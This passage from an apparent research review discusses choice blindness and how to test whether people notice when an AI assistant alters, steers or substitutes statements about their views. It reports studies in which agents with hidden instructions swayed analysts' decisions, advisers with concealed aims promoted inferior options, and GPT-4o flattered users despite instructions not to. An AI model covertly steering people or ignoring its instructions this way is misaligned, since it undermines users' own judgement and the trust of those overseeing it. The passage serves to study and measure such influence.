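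People who expect errors could also get used to letting them pass. In the experiment with photographs, nine of the ten participants who never objected said afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. After the test, researchers can ask participants how reliable they thought the assistant was and what they did when they saw something wrong.

Finally, the assistant may not write what the researchers planned. In another part of his study, Wu told fifteen language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. With their first answer still in the conversation, nine of the models each accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. A model with access to a participant's real ratings might also correct the altered summary, or confirm the original answer when the participant asks. The faithful control can also contain unplanned changes, since models sometimes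 change the meaning of a text when asked only to correct its grammar.

The simplest solution is to have ordinary software fill in fixed sentences, and to use a live model only where the wording doesn't matter. But in Wu's first run, a coding mistake gave two models a false account of their choice in a condition that should have given them an accurate one. Researchers therefore need to check every line against the plan before the participant sees it, and keep a copy of what appeared on screen. If a live model writes the summary, someone who doesn't know which group the participant is in should also compare the summary's meaning with the planned answer.

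### Signs that a test has gone wrong

If participants don't care about the statements, they will accept almost any alteration, and the result will look like widespread choice blindness. The warning signs are low confidence on the first form, many ratings near the midpoint, and frequent changes of side when the group without a summary rates the statements again. In Rieznik and colleagues' survey, people caught only about a quarter of the alterations to answers they had held weakly. Altering only ratings well away from the midpoint helps, but the results then apply only to fairly firm opinions.

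Some participants may have read the scale backwards. Suppose someone believes that security matters more than freedom but enters 20, thinking that low numbers mean agreement. If an altered summary says she agrees, she will rightly confirm it, but the researchers will count her as having missed a reversal. In the faithful control, the same mistake leads people to edit lines that match the answers they entered, moving them to the opposite side of the scale. If this happens more than occasionally, the form is at fault.

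An alteration can also be too small to contradict the original answer. One participant in the study of Clinton and Trump had rated Clinton far more experienced, at 94 on a scale where 50 meant no difference. The researchers moved the rating to 59, and he explained that both candidates were experienced in their fields, which he could also have said about his original answer. The change suited a study of moderation, but it would be a poor test of whether people accept the opposite of their view. Before using an alteration, researchers can show both versions to people outside the study and ask whether one person could sensibly hold both.

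If seeing one altered line makes participants suspicious of the next, they will edit the second altered line more often than the first. If they become suspicious of the whole summary, they will also edit accurate lines that follow an altered one more often than the control group, which sees a faithful summary. This did not happen in the Argentine survey, where both groups edited accurate answers at a rate close to 7%, even though one of those answers came after an altered one. If suspicion has spread, researchers can still use responses to the first altered line each person saw, because every line before it was accurate.

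## Designing a test when there is no earlier answer

A test that alters a person's earlier answer can't be used when there isn't one, and people often turn to an assistant before they have an answer. Someone who wants help describing what she looks for in a job may read "I value independence more than security" in the assistant's first draft without ever having compared the two. If she approves the sentence, she hasn't overlooked a change, because she never gave an earlier answer. But she might have approved the opposite sentence just as readily, or a sentence about somebody else.

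Researchers can use a randomised lean, in which chance decides which of two defensible options the assistant favours, to find out whether a participant would have approved the opposite. They can also show her a decoy description, which the assistant presents as hers but which is about another person or nobody in particular, to find out whether she would have approved a description of somebody else.

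### Coin flips behind an analysis

The fullest example of a randomised lean comes from data analysis. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), 50 analysts used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to help estimate the effect of a fictional farming cooperative's advisory service from synthetic data. About 40% of the cooperative's members had paid for the service, and its board wanted to know whether to expand it or close it. The service had to raise farm productivity by roughly 3 to 4% to be worth expanding.

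The analysts had to make four decisions before they could give the board an estimate. For example, the board hadn't defined productivity, so the analysts had to choose a measure. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists two options for each decision, either of which a competent analyst could defend. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. The report also gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured.

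| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | All farms equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences), or compare levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Only those enrolled in the service, or the full membership | 81% |

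For each analyst and each decision, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. A fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat the favoured option as its own view, bring it up when the analysis reached that point and make the strongest case for it that the data allowed. The agent was not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its view. The analysts knew nothing about the flips.

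### How much depended on the flip

Across the four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. This figure overstates the agent's influence, because a coin flip determined which option it favoured, and analysts who ignored it would still have matched it half the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore also compared how often analysts chose a given option when the agent favoured it and when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 83.

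The two figures describe the same result. Call the two options A and B. If the coin picks each equally often, then

agreement = 50% + ½ × (share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when it favours B),

which here gives 50 + 36 = 86%. Assuming that nobody picked an option just because the agent opposed it, 72% of the choices depended on the flip. The other 28% would have been the same either way, and half of those matched the agent by luck.

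The effect on the final recommendation is much less certain. When the agent favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured closure. The estimated effect was 17 points (p = 0.069), so a difference this large would occur about seven times in a hundred if the agent's lean had no effect. Each analyst made only one recommendation but four decisions, so there is far less data on recommendations. The researchers also note that once analysts had an estimate, their recommendation depended largely on whether that estimate cleared the board's threshold.

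The agent may therefore have influenced the recommendation mainly through the earlier decisions. The leans on those decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the service, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating with new participants. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article, notes that the researchers preregistered their main analyses only after 17 people had started. The late registration hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it is one more reason to be cautious about the 17-point effect.

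In 38 cases, analysts did have an earlier answer, because they had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. They switched sides in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed, and the researchers estimated the effect of disagreement at 53 percentage points. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. When the agent recommended something else on two of the decisions, he replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation". He may have been convinced or may have wanted to get on with the job.

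### Influence the analysts did not mention

Afterwards, the analysts explained each choice in a questionnaire, without being able to reread the conversation. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The study measured unacknowledged influence, because the analysts left out the agent's part in their choices. This differs from choice blindness because nobody replaced those choices, and the analysts remembered most of them correctly.

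Analysts who didn't mention the agent may still have been aware of its influence. The questionnaire asked why they had preferred one option, and an analyst persuaded by a colleague would probably also give the argument without mentioning the colleague. To find out whether people know where their reasons came from, a study has to ask them directly. The ownership ratings are also less odd than they look, because they concerned the recommendation, where the effect of the lean was least certain. An analyst who had read the results and weighed them against the threshold could reasonably call the recommendation hers. A study of this kind should ask about ownership separately for each decision.

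Confidence did not indicate influence either. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions reported an average confidence of 71 out of 100 in their recommendation, compared with 73 for the others. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that six analysts guessed that the study was about AI's influence, but none suspected that the agent's views were random. The Transmitter describes an experiment without AI in which manipulated listing prices swayed estate agents as much as students. The students admitted being influenced, while the estate agents largely denied it.

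There is little reason to expect 72 points from an assistant that helps people describe themselves, because the researchers had told this agent to argue for one side, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Wright suggests that experienced farmers might have been harder to sway. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, calls the task fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suggests that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them and when the AI's lean fits their own biases. On that view, people should resist more when the question is what they value. But someone wondering whether she values independence more than security has nothing as definite as an analyst's data to check a claim against.

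### Assistants with an opinion or a hidden aim

In an earlier study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. The assistant's opinion influenced the opinions that 500 independent judges found in the posts, and also the writers' answers to a later survey about their attitudes.

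The survey result is more informative, because people may accept a suggested phrase just to save typing. But writing may itself have caused some of the shift, as it did for the students in Bem and McConnell's essay experiment.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two experiments with 2,582 people writing about social issues. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not realise that its suggestions were biased. Warning participants about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect. Röttger and colleagues' warning that AI exaggerates opinions did not work either. So researchers may be able to tell everyone at the start that the assistant might favour one side, and the test would still work.

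In an experiment published in *PNAS* in September 2026, Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave participants choices that had a right answer, which social media and the farming analysis lacked. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, and the researchers had designed one to be the best. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again. One adviser was neutral. Another had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and a third had the same instruction plus a set of established influence tactics.

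The advisers with a hidden aim increased the preference for inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Adding influence tactics did not reliably increase the effect. Most people still found these advisers helpful. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% said so, compared with 98% for the neutral adviser. Some participants mentioned, without being asked, that the adviser might have had an ulterior motive.

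Sabour and colleagues made one option better by design, so they could tell that the advice had made people's choices worse. Researchers can't do this for a choice between independence and security. The study also asked people to rate the options before the conversation, which shows how far each person moved but gives everyone an earlier answer. People who have just rated four options have had to think about them, and may be harder to sway than people who first meet the question in the assistant's draft. Researchers don't need a first rating if they randomise which option the assistant favours, because they can compare people whose assistants favoured different options.

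### Giving an assistant a lean about a person

Suppose an assistant helps people write a short statement of what they want from work. At several points it proposes a sentence that favours one value from a pair, such as independence and security. A separate coin flip for each person and each pair decides which value the sentence favours. The assistant gives an honest reason based on what the person has told it, and the person can accept the sentence, edit it or ask for another. For this example pair, the result is the difference in how often final statements favour independence between people for whom the assistant proposed independence and people for whom it proposed security.

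Both sentences have to fit everything the person has said so far. If she has mentioned leaving her last job because her manager checked every e-mail, one sentence will fit better than the other. People outside the study can read the conversation up to that point and judge whether both sentences fit, without knowing which one the coin picked. As in the protocol for altered summaries, the program should also check each pair itself before the coin flip and skip any that fail.

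Without the coin, an assistant would probably make similar suggestions to everyone. When the farming agent had no instructions to favour anything, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. If an assistant proposed independence to every user and most of them accepted, researchers couldn't tell whether it had influenced them or whether most people already wanted independence.

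Two more groups would help explain any effect. In one, the assistant would make the best case for each value, and in the other it would ask for the person's view before offering its own. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest both as ways to reduce deference. In their study, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and it stated its view first in 77% of decisions. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The study did not randomize who spoke first, so these figures cannot show whether the order mattered.

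A live model may also ignore its instructions. Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined 17,930 turns from conversations in which GPT-4o helped people reflect on their careers. The model followed rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on the length of replies. But it praised people in half of its turns despite an instruction not to flatter them, and it almost never offered the gentle challenges it was supposed to. In a study that randomly assigns the side the assistant takes, raters should therefore check whether it proposed that side, whether its reasons were true to the conversation and whether, across conversations, it argued equally well for both sides. Conversations in which it failed to take its assigned side should stay in the main comparison. It may have given way because the person had already made her view clear, and leaving those cases out would make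 the assistant look more influential than it was.

### Following a good argument

It is often sensible to take an agent's advice. Of the 11 analysts who chose to do the farming task without AI, six made errors that invalidated their results, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. Those working without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. The groups may have differed in other ways, since people chose whether to use AI. Still, an analyst who hears a sound argument from a competent agent on a close decision has good reason to accept it, and researchers should not count that as a failure of judgement.

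Randomly assigning which option the agent favours lets researchers measure its influence without assuming that anyone chose badly. Yield per hectare had the same strengths and weaknesses in both conditions, so its merits cannot explain why far more analysts chose it when the agent favoured it. The difference came from which option the agent argued for, even if every argument was honest and every analyst was right to find it persuasive.

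Whether the influence does harm depends on how people use the result. A single analyst loses little by choosing one defensible measure over another. If thousands of analysts use an agent that always favours the same measure, their agreement will look like independent support for it. The same goes for values. The woman who accepts "I value independence more than security" may have thought about it and found it true, and nobody is in a position to correct her. But a company or government that collects such statements to find out what people value would partly be collecting the assistant's suggestions.

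### Descriptions that fit anyone

People may also approve a description because it would suit almost everybody. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated this in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them the same personality sketch, supposedly based on their own answers. On average, the students rated how well it described them at about 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. The sketch consisted of 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book, including one that the reader is outgoing at some times and reserved at others.

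The students may have been right that the sketch described them, since most people are outgoing at some times and reserved at others. But they mistakenly took the fit as a sign that the test had found out something about them. Forer gave no student a genuine profile, so he couldn't say whether they would have rated one higher than the generic sketch. A study with decoys allows that comparison by giving some people a description based on their own answers and others a decoy in the same format.

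### Chatbots that draft people's values

This comparison is especially useful when an assistant interviews people and drafts a statement of their values for them to approve. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) use a chatbot this way to collect values that could guide AI behaviour. Each person gets a "values card", a short account of what they think matters in a particular situation. Participants also judge whether one card is wiser than another in the same situation, and the researchers combine these judgements into a "moral graph". In a trial with 500 Americans, 89% said they felt well represented by the process.

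That is a good result for the process, but it doesn't show that the cards captured anything particular to the people who approved them. Almost anyone would like a card about listening carefully before giving advice. To test this, the researchers could randomly assign each person to see the card from their own conversation, a card from another participant's conversation about the same situation, or a generic card.

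The following figures are invented. Two assistants each interview 300 people, and 100 people see each kind of card. They all believe the card is based on their own conversation. They rate from 0 to 100 how well it describes them and say whether they approve it.

| Card shown | Assistant A: average rating | Assistant A: approved | Assistant B: average rating | Assistant B: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
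| The person's own | 84 | 90% | 78 | 82% |
| Another participant's | 81 | 87% | 49 | 41% |
| Generic | 83 | 89% | 60 | 55% |

With Assistant A, 90% of people approve their own card and 87% approve a stranger's, a difference of only 3 percentage points. With Assistant B, the difference is 41 points. Fewer people approve their own card from B, so B would score lower in a test that used only people's own cards, but their approval is much better evidence that the card reflects what they said. Any one person's approval is still weak evidence, because 55% also approve B's generic card.

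A decoy card describing a stranger tests whether the assistant's description fits this person rather than someone else, and a generic decoy tests whether it does better than vague, pleasant statements. If people reject strangers' cards but like the generic card as much as their own, the assistant has probably avoided mistakes by saying very little about them.

High approval of strangers' cards may reflect shared values rather than careless approval. Asked how to help a friend in trouble, many people will mention honesty and kindness, and each could truthfully approve another's card. Such agreement would be welcome to anyone looking for common ground, as Klingefjord and colleagues are. To separate shared values from careless approval, people outside the study can compare each decoy with the participant's conversation. If participants approve decoys that conflict with what they said as often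 as decoys that agree with it, shared values cannot be the reason. However, a decoy that contradicts an explicit statement is close to a substitution, and researchers who want to study substitutions will get clearer results from the protocol for altered summaries.

Participants may also recognise a decoy for trivial reasons. If someone talked about her work as a nurse and receives a card that mentions a classroom, she will reject it without considering the values. Researchers should remove such details from every card, including people's own, and match the cards for length, tone and flattery. They should also show each person only one card at first. Someone who sees two side by side can pick out the one that echoes her own phrases, even if she would have accepted the other card on its own.

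A rating of the whole card can hide a single false line. Someone might rate her card at 85 because four of its five sentences are right, even though the assistant made up the fifth. A more demanding version would replace one sentence in each person's card with a sentence from another participant's card and ask for a rating of every line. Like the test with altered summaries, it needs a control with faithful cards.

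### Choosing between the designs

A randomised lean is suitable when the assistant helps someone choose between a few positions. It needs at least two options the person could reasonably accept, so it can't be used when their earlier remarks clearly favour one side. A decoy is suitable for longer descriptions, where people may approve anything pleasant. It works even when nobody can name two opposing options, but it needs a pool of other people's descriptions on the same subject.

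The designs can also give different results for the same assistant. Suppose its cards describe each person in accurate detail but always rank independence above security. The assistant would do well in a test with decoys, because people would reject strangers' cards, but the ranking might still be the assistant's own. To check for this, researchers can have it draft two cards from the same conversation, identical except for which value comes first, and show the person one at random. If people approve both versions equally often, their approval is no evidence of which value they put first, even if the rest of the card describes them well.

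## Deciding whether a person noticed

A participant who reads an altered line may say at once that it isn't what she answered. She may also hesitate and then confirm it, correct it as if the mistake were her own, or say nothing at first and mention it at the end. Researchers have to decide which of these responses count as noticing, and their choice can greatly change the detection rate for the same study.

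Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping, had them rate statements about it, and secretly altered three of each person's answers. Three people said during the discussion that an altered answer was not theirs, and five more voiced suspicion when questioned at the end. By that count, 85% of participants noticed nothing, yet participants corrected 61% of the altered answers. Most of them thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. One said, "I was sloppy when I filled this out. I'm sorry!" They had seen that the answer was wrong but did not suspect that anyone had changed it.

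### Strict and lenient scoring

Under a strict rule, a participant has noticed an altered answer only if she says, when she sees it, that it is not the answer she gave. Under a lenient rule, any hesitation, correction or later suspicion counts as noticing.

The table shows both rules applied to an invented participant in the protocol for altered summaries. She had given 80 to the statement about security and 24 to the one about honesty.

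| Line in the summary | What she says and does | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: you disagree that tradition matters more than change (30) | "Hm. Yes, I suppose so." She confirms it. | No objection | Noticed a change |
| Altered: you disagree that security matters more than freedom (27) | "Did I? Well, freedom is important." She confirms it. | Missed | Noticed |
| Accurate: you disagree that ambition matters more than contentment (25) | She confirms it at once. | No objection | No sign |
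| Altered: you agree that honesty matters more than kindness (70) | "I must have moved the slider the wrong way." She changes 70 to 30. | Missed | Noticed |

The strict rule gives her a detection rate of 0% and the lenient rule 100%. The strict rule is clearly wrong about honesty, because she saw the mismatch and blamed herself. The lenient rule may be wrong about security, since "Did I?" could mean that she remembered her answer or only that the sentence surprised her. It also counts an accurate line as a change she noticed.

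Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by recording each sign separately, choosing the main rule before they see the data, and reporting the results under both rules. Whoever scores the transcripts should not know which lines were altered. The scorers also need to agree on which moments count. One participant in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reacted to the first two altered photographs with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that", then gave reasons for choosing them. The researchers describe this person as giving no indication of detection while explaining the choices.

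Published detection rates also depend on whether researchers include what people say afterwards. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) counted a later detection only if the participant could pick out the altered pair of faces. Including these later detections added a few percentage points to the rate, while a similar count in the experiment with photographs added far more.

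| Study and material | Objected at the time | Objected at the time or identified later |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, neutral faces | 28% | 34% |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, faces | 60% | 72% |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, colour photographs | 56% | 92% |

### Questions after the test

Researchers usually begin with open questions and become more pointed, so that they learn what people volunteer before giving anything away. For a test with an assistant, the sequence could be:

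1. How did you find the conversation?
2. Did anything about it seem odd?
3. Did you notice anything strange about the summary of your answers?
4. If the assistant had changed some of your answers, do you think you would have noticed?
5. For some participants, we changed some of the answers in the summary. Do you think we changed any of yours?
6. Which ones?

The last question Stille and colleagues asked was whether people had noticed anything strange in the questionnaires. They recommend that later studies also tell people about the alterations and ask them to point out the ones in their own questionnaires. The general question should come first, because knowing about the alterations could change how people answer it. An online form should therefore show one question at a time and not let people go back.

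People who are told that researchers changed some of their answers have a reason to say they noticed. It is embarrassing to admit missing a change to your own opinions, and people may sincerely remember a moment's hesitation as suspicion. In the experiment with faces, 11 of 20 participants mentioned the swaps before the researchers revealed them. Afterwards, all 22 who answered the question claimed to have noticed. The researchers infer that many had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. That may be true of some, but the participants then identified only 43% of the swaps, and about a third of the pairs they picked had not been altered.

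If 30% of people in the faithful control, who saw an accurate summary, also say that the researchers changed it, a similar share of the claims in the group that saw an altered one may not be evidence of noticing.

Asking people to identify the altered lines is more demanding, but people can fail this test even if they noticed the changes. In the experiment with faces, participants later picked out only 53% of the swaps they had objected to. People can also pass without having noticed, because someone who learns that a summary contains errors may work out which line was wrong by asking herself what she believes.

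*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) shows that people can remember their original answers even after letting altered ones pass. Its 88 participants rated how likeable 20 faces seemed, then explained some of the ratings, three of which the researchers had moved by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants let about 41% of these changes pass. But when the researchers told them about the changes and asked for their original ratings, participants gave the altered rating in only 3% of cases. They may have noticed the changes and kept quiet, or remembered their ratings but had no reason to compare them with the ones in front of them.

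### Pupils and confidence

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* looked for detection that people did not report by measuring pupil size, which increases when something surprises a person. After each of the eight altered choices, the rejected photograph stayed on the screen for five seconds while an eye tracker recorded the participant's pupils. Pupils were wider than after unaltered choices, even when the participant did not object, and their size did not differ significantly between alterations that people reported and those they did not.

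The wider pupils show that participants responded differently to the altered pictures, but not that they knew why. Researchers at Lund had earlier found the same widening in people who accepted a swap, and attributed it to mental effort rather than awareness. In the experiment with faces, pupils also widened after swaps that participants neither mentioned at the time nor picked out later. Participants may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, or their pupils may have responded to something they never became aware of. Pupil size is also a poor guide to one person's response to one picture. It identified altered choices correctly 65.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and could not predict whether the participant would object.

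People's answers before the debriefing are better evidence. When the researchers asked whether anything about the photograph experiment had seemed special, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changed pictures. One who had never objected reported seeing "the wrong picture" from time to time. So participants sometimes noticed changes without objecting, and a study that counted only objections would have overestimated choice blindness. The same caution applies to the low rate of objections in Wu's annotation experiment.

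It is much harder to say how common covert detection was. The researchers estimate that participants had noticed about two thirds of the swaps they did not report, but this counts every swap that someone later said they had noticed at the time. The researchers acknowledge that participants could have worked some of these out afterwards. The share also differed between the experiments, at 83% for photographs and 29% for faces. Half of the pictures that people had to explain were swaps, so even someone who missed the first few had more chances to become suspicious than a test with two altered lines would give them.

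Rieznik and colleagues looked for a trace of the original answer in people's confidence ratings. In their Argentine web survey, 816 people changed neither of their two altered political answers. Of these, 60% were less confident in both altered answers than in the two unaltered ones. If alteration made no difference to confidence, each of the six possible pairs of answers would be equally likely to receive the two lowest ratings, so the altered pair would do so about 17% of the time.

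Part of this difference arises because the survey always moved altered answers to a mild 40 or 60, and people are less confident in mild answers. When the researchers compared altered answers with unaltered ones of similar strength, average confidence was 74 for the altered answers and 80 for the unaltered ones. This gap was smaller than the original difference but appeared for all twelve statements.

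The researchers call this "unconscious detection", but they inferred that participants were unaware of the change because they didn't want to correct the answer. Some may have noticed the change and not cared, and others may not have detected it at all. Someone who strongly supports a policy will feel unsure about a lukewarm answer because it doesn't match her opinion, even if she has forgotten what she put. The drop in confidence suggests that the original opinion still had some influence, which helps in judging whether the altered answer persuaded people, but it doesn't show that they were aware of the change.

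### Politeness and other reasons for silence

A participant may notice the wrong answer and say nothing because she doesn't want to accuse the experimenter of a mistake or a trick. This explanation is most plausible when the experimenter sits opposite her and has just handed her the answer. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* suggests that such reluctance may have reduced objections in the early experiments with card tricks.

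People who admit to having kept quiet often give reasons other than sparing the experimenter's feelings, such as thinking that the swaps were part of the experiment. In the experiment with photographs, 13 people who had objected to some swaps explained why they let others pass, and 11 of them said they thought they had pressed the wrong key. They chose their answers from a list, however, and people may find it easier to admit to a slip than to timidity.

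Other evidence also limits how much politeness can explain. According to Marchant and colleagues, differences in compliance and in the wish for social approval have consistently not explained who objects, although *Restoring sight in choice blindness* calls the results mixed. Stille and colleagues point out that nearly all their participants were willing, in front of two experimenters, to contradict an answer they had supposedly just given. In the Argentine web survey, people kept more than half of the altered answers even though there was nobody to offend.

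The clearest evidence that people really do miss changes comes from an experiment that allowed them to object. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) describes an online study in which 200 people chose between faces and could reject a returned face by pressing a button labelled "I actually preferred the other face". Half knew that some returned faces would be wrong and had instructions to look for them. Politeness can hardly explain why this half still missed 24% of the swaps.

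The other half had no warning and missed 58%. Some of the 34-point difference must come from people looking more carefully after a warning. Some may also come from people who would have noticed anyway but needed encouragement to say so, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### When people expect mistakes

Marchant and colleagues changed what people expected without telling them to look for swaps. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer and gave a reason by clicking one of seven buttons, one of which said "I chose the other card". The computer swapped the chosen face in the seventh, tenth and fourteenth rounds. After the eighth round, a fake Windows error interrupted two of the three groups, and an actor posing as a researcher came to fix it. He acted confident and capable with one group and told the other that he didn't really know how to deal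 with the problem.

Before the interruption, the groups had detected similarly few swaps. In the next altered round, 44% of those who had met the incompetent researcher reported the swap, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last altered round, the groups no longer differed significantly.

Two further experiments introduced the cue before the task began. In a study of 41 students, the actor played a fellow participant in the waiting room and either praised or criticized the laboratory. In an online study of 442 people, the welcome message made the researchers seem either more or less experienced. In both experiments, people who expected less competence reported more swaps, but only in the first altered round. In the waiting-room experiment, the reporting rate in that round was 25% for that group and 0% for the other.

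The people with low expectations also objected more often to faces that the computer had not swapped. These false alarms were rare, at 2.9% compared with 0.4% in the waiting-room experiment and 3.9% compared with 2.4% online. But they suggest that people had become more willing to object, whether or not they had also become better at noticing. In the first experiment, false alarms did not differ significantly between the groups.

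To explain the results, Marchant and colleagues suppose that a swap gives people an uncertain sense that something is wrong, and that people report it only if this sense is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how likely they think an error is and on the drawbacks of speaking up. The researchers believe that their cues mainly affected how likely an error seemed. The first experiment fits this explanation better than one based on politeness, since it would seem, if anything, less polite to point out another mistake to a man who has just admitted he is out of his depth.

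On this account, people should readily correct an AI assistant, since they expect it to make errors, and typing a correction takes a few seconds and embarrasses nobody. If they say nothing, politeness is a less likely reason than it would be with a human experimenter.

Even when correcting an assistant is easy, someone who notices a wrong line in a summary she will never use has no particular reason to correct it. Her silence may therefore reflect indifference rather than the tact that would keep her from correcting a person. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of participants that the assistant will use the summary for something they care about, such as choosing which jobs to show them. More corrections in that half would show that low stakes had kept some people in the other half quiet or had made them read carelessly. In either case, results from a summary without consequences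 would not apply to one that matters.

### Measures that separate noticing from objecting

No single measure can do this for every altered line, but several together can narrow the range.

A correction button beside every line, as easy to press as the one for confirming, removes most of the effort of objecting, but its wording needs care. In their online experiment, Marchant and colleagues replaced "I chose the other card" with "I actually prefer the other face", because the original wording might suggest that swaps could occur. But someone who has changed her mind could truthfully press the new button. A neutral button, "Change this line", followed by a question about why, may work better. The options could be that she gave a different answer, entered this one by mistake, or now thinks differently. The question makes changing a line slightly more work than confirming it, and the first option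 may make people suspicious of later lines. The button also misses people who noticed a change but didn't bother to press it.

Paying people to spot errors gives those who would otherwise stay quiet a reason to speak up. The researchers in the photograph experiment offered no such payment. They told some participants that choosing the right pictures would improve their chances in a prize draw, although everyone actually had the same chance. This made no significant difference to how often participants reported swaps, but it gave them no reason to point out errors. Announcing a payment in advance tells people to look for errors, so it measures what they can notice rather than what they would notice in ordinary use. Researchers can instead announce it after people have finished with the summary, when it can no longer affect how carefully they read. Participants would earn money for each altered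 line they identified and lose some for each accurate line they picked. Some would still identify altered lines by working out what they must have answered, and others would have forgotten what they noticed.

Confidence ratings can reveal doubts that people don't act on, provided the question is about whether they gave the answer. "How sure are you that this is the answer you gave?" measures this directly, while "How sure are you of this opinion?" mixes doubt about the opinion with doubt about where the answer came from. Because the first question also prompts people to check, it should come after they have confirmed or changed the line, and preferably after the last line. A low rating may still mean only that the answer seems unlike them, not that they noticed anything when they read it.

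Response times can be measured without people knowing. In the Lund eye-tracking study, participants took longer over swaps they accepted than over unaltered choices. A program can easily record how long each line stays on screen before someone confirms it, and researchers can compare the times for the same statement in the altered and faithful groups. But a slow response may come from surprise, difficulty agreeing with an unfamiliar position, or a message arriving on the participant's phone. Someone who notices an error and immediately decides to ignore it may be as quick as someone who missed it. Response times are therefore more useful for comparing groups than for classifying individuals.

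False alarms, or objections to accurate lines, show how readily people object in general. If researchers don't count them, a more suspicious group will look more observant. Researchers can later combine them with objections to altered lines to estimate how well people tell the two kinds of line apart. False alarms are an imperfect baseline because some people who object are correcting a slip or have really changed their minds. They are also rare. If people object to 3% of accurate lines, 100 participants who each see four will produce about 12 false alarms, too few to compare groups precisely.

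## How often people miss changes to statements about themselves

Most of the experiments above altered opinions on public questions or choices between pictures. People might catch changes to statements about themselves more easily, since they know more about their own health and behavior than anyone else does. Psychologists at Maastricht University tested this by altering what people had said about their symptoms and past misdeeds. In one experiment people missed about one change in seven, while in another more than four in five people accepted a change.

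### What researchers have altered

The work on symptoms began with *Misinformation increases symptom reporting* (Merckelbach, Jelicic and Pieters, 2011). The researchers had 78 students rate their psychological symptoms, then falsely told them that they had rated two of the symptoms fairly high. In an interview, 63% did not notice the discrepancy. In *Symptom self-reports are susceptible to misinformation* (2018), an interviewer raised one of each student's ratings and lowered another. About 82% accepted the raised rating and 67% accepted the lowered one.

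A student may find it awkward to contradict an interviewer who seems to be reading from the student's own form. *Worsening of Self-Reported Symptoms Through Suggestive Feedback* (2020) therefore used a bogus computer program that supposedly analysed people's ratings. The program returned four ratings accurately and raised two others by two points. Of the 80 participants, 49 accepted both raised ratings. The paper gives this as 66%, which implies that the analysis included about 74 people. This experiment comes closest of all to an assistant's summary, because a program returned a mixture of accurate and altered statements.

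People were much better at noticing changes to statements about their own misdeeds. In *Yes, I have sometimes stolen bikes* (2013), Sauerland and other Maastricht researchers had 67 people answer 18 questions about rules they had broken. An experimenter then questioned each person about four of the answers, after altering two of them. Participants missed only 20 of the 134 changes at the time.

After their experiment with pupils and classroom chairs, Sauerland and colleagues tested 117 children aged 7 to 10. In each of four rounds, a child chose between two plastic toys, and the experimenter put both into a box through separate openings. In two of the rounds, she switched the toys inside the box, took out the one the child had rejected and asked why the child had chosen it. The children were choosing objects rather than describing themselves, but the experiment is useful here because the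 researchers varied how much the choice concerned the child.

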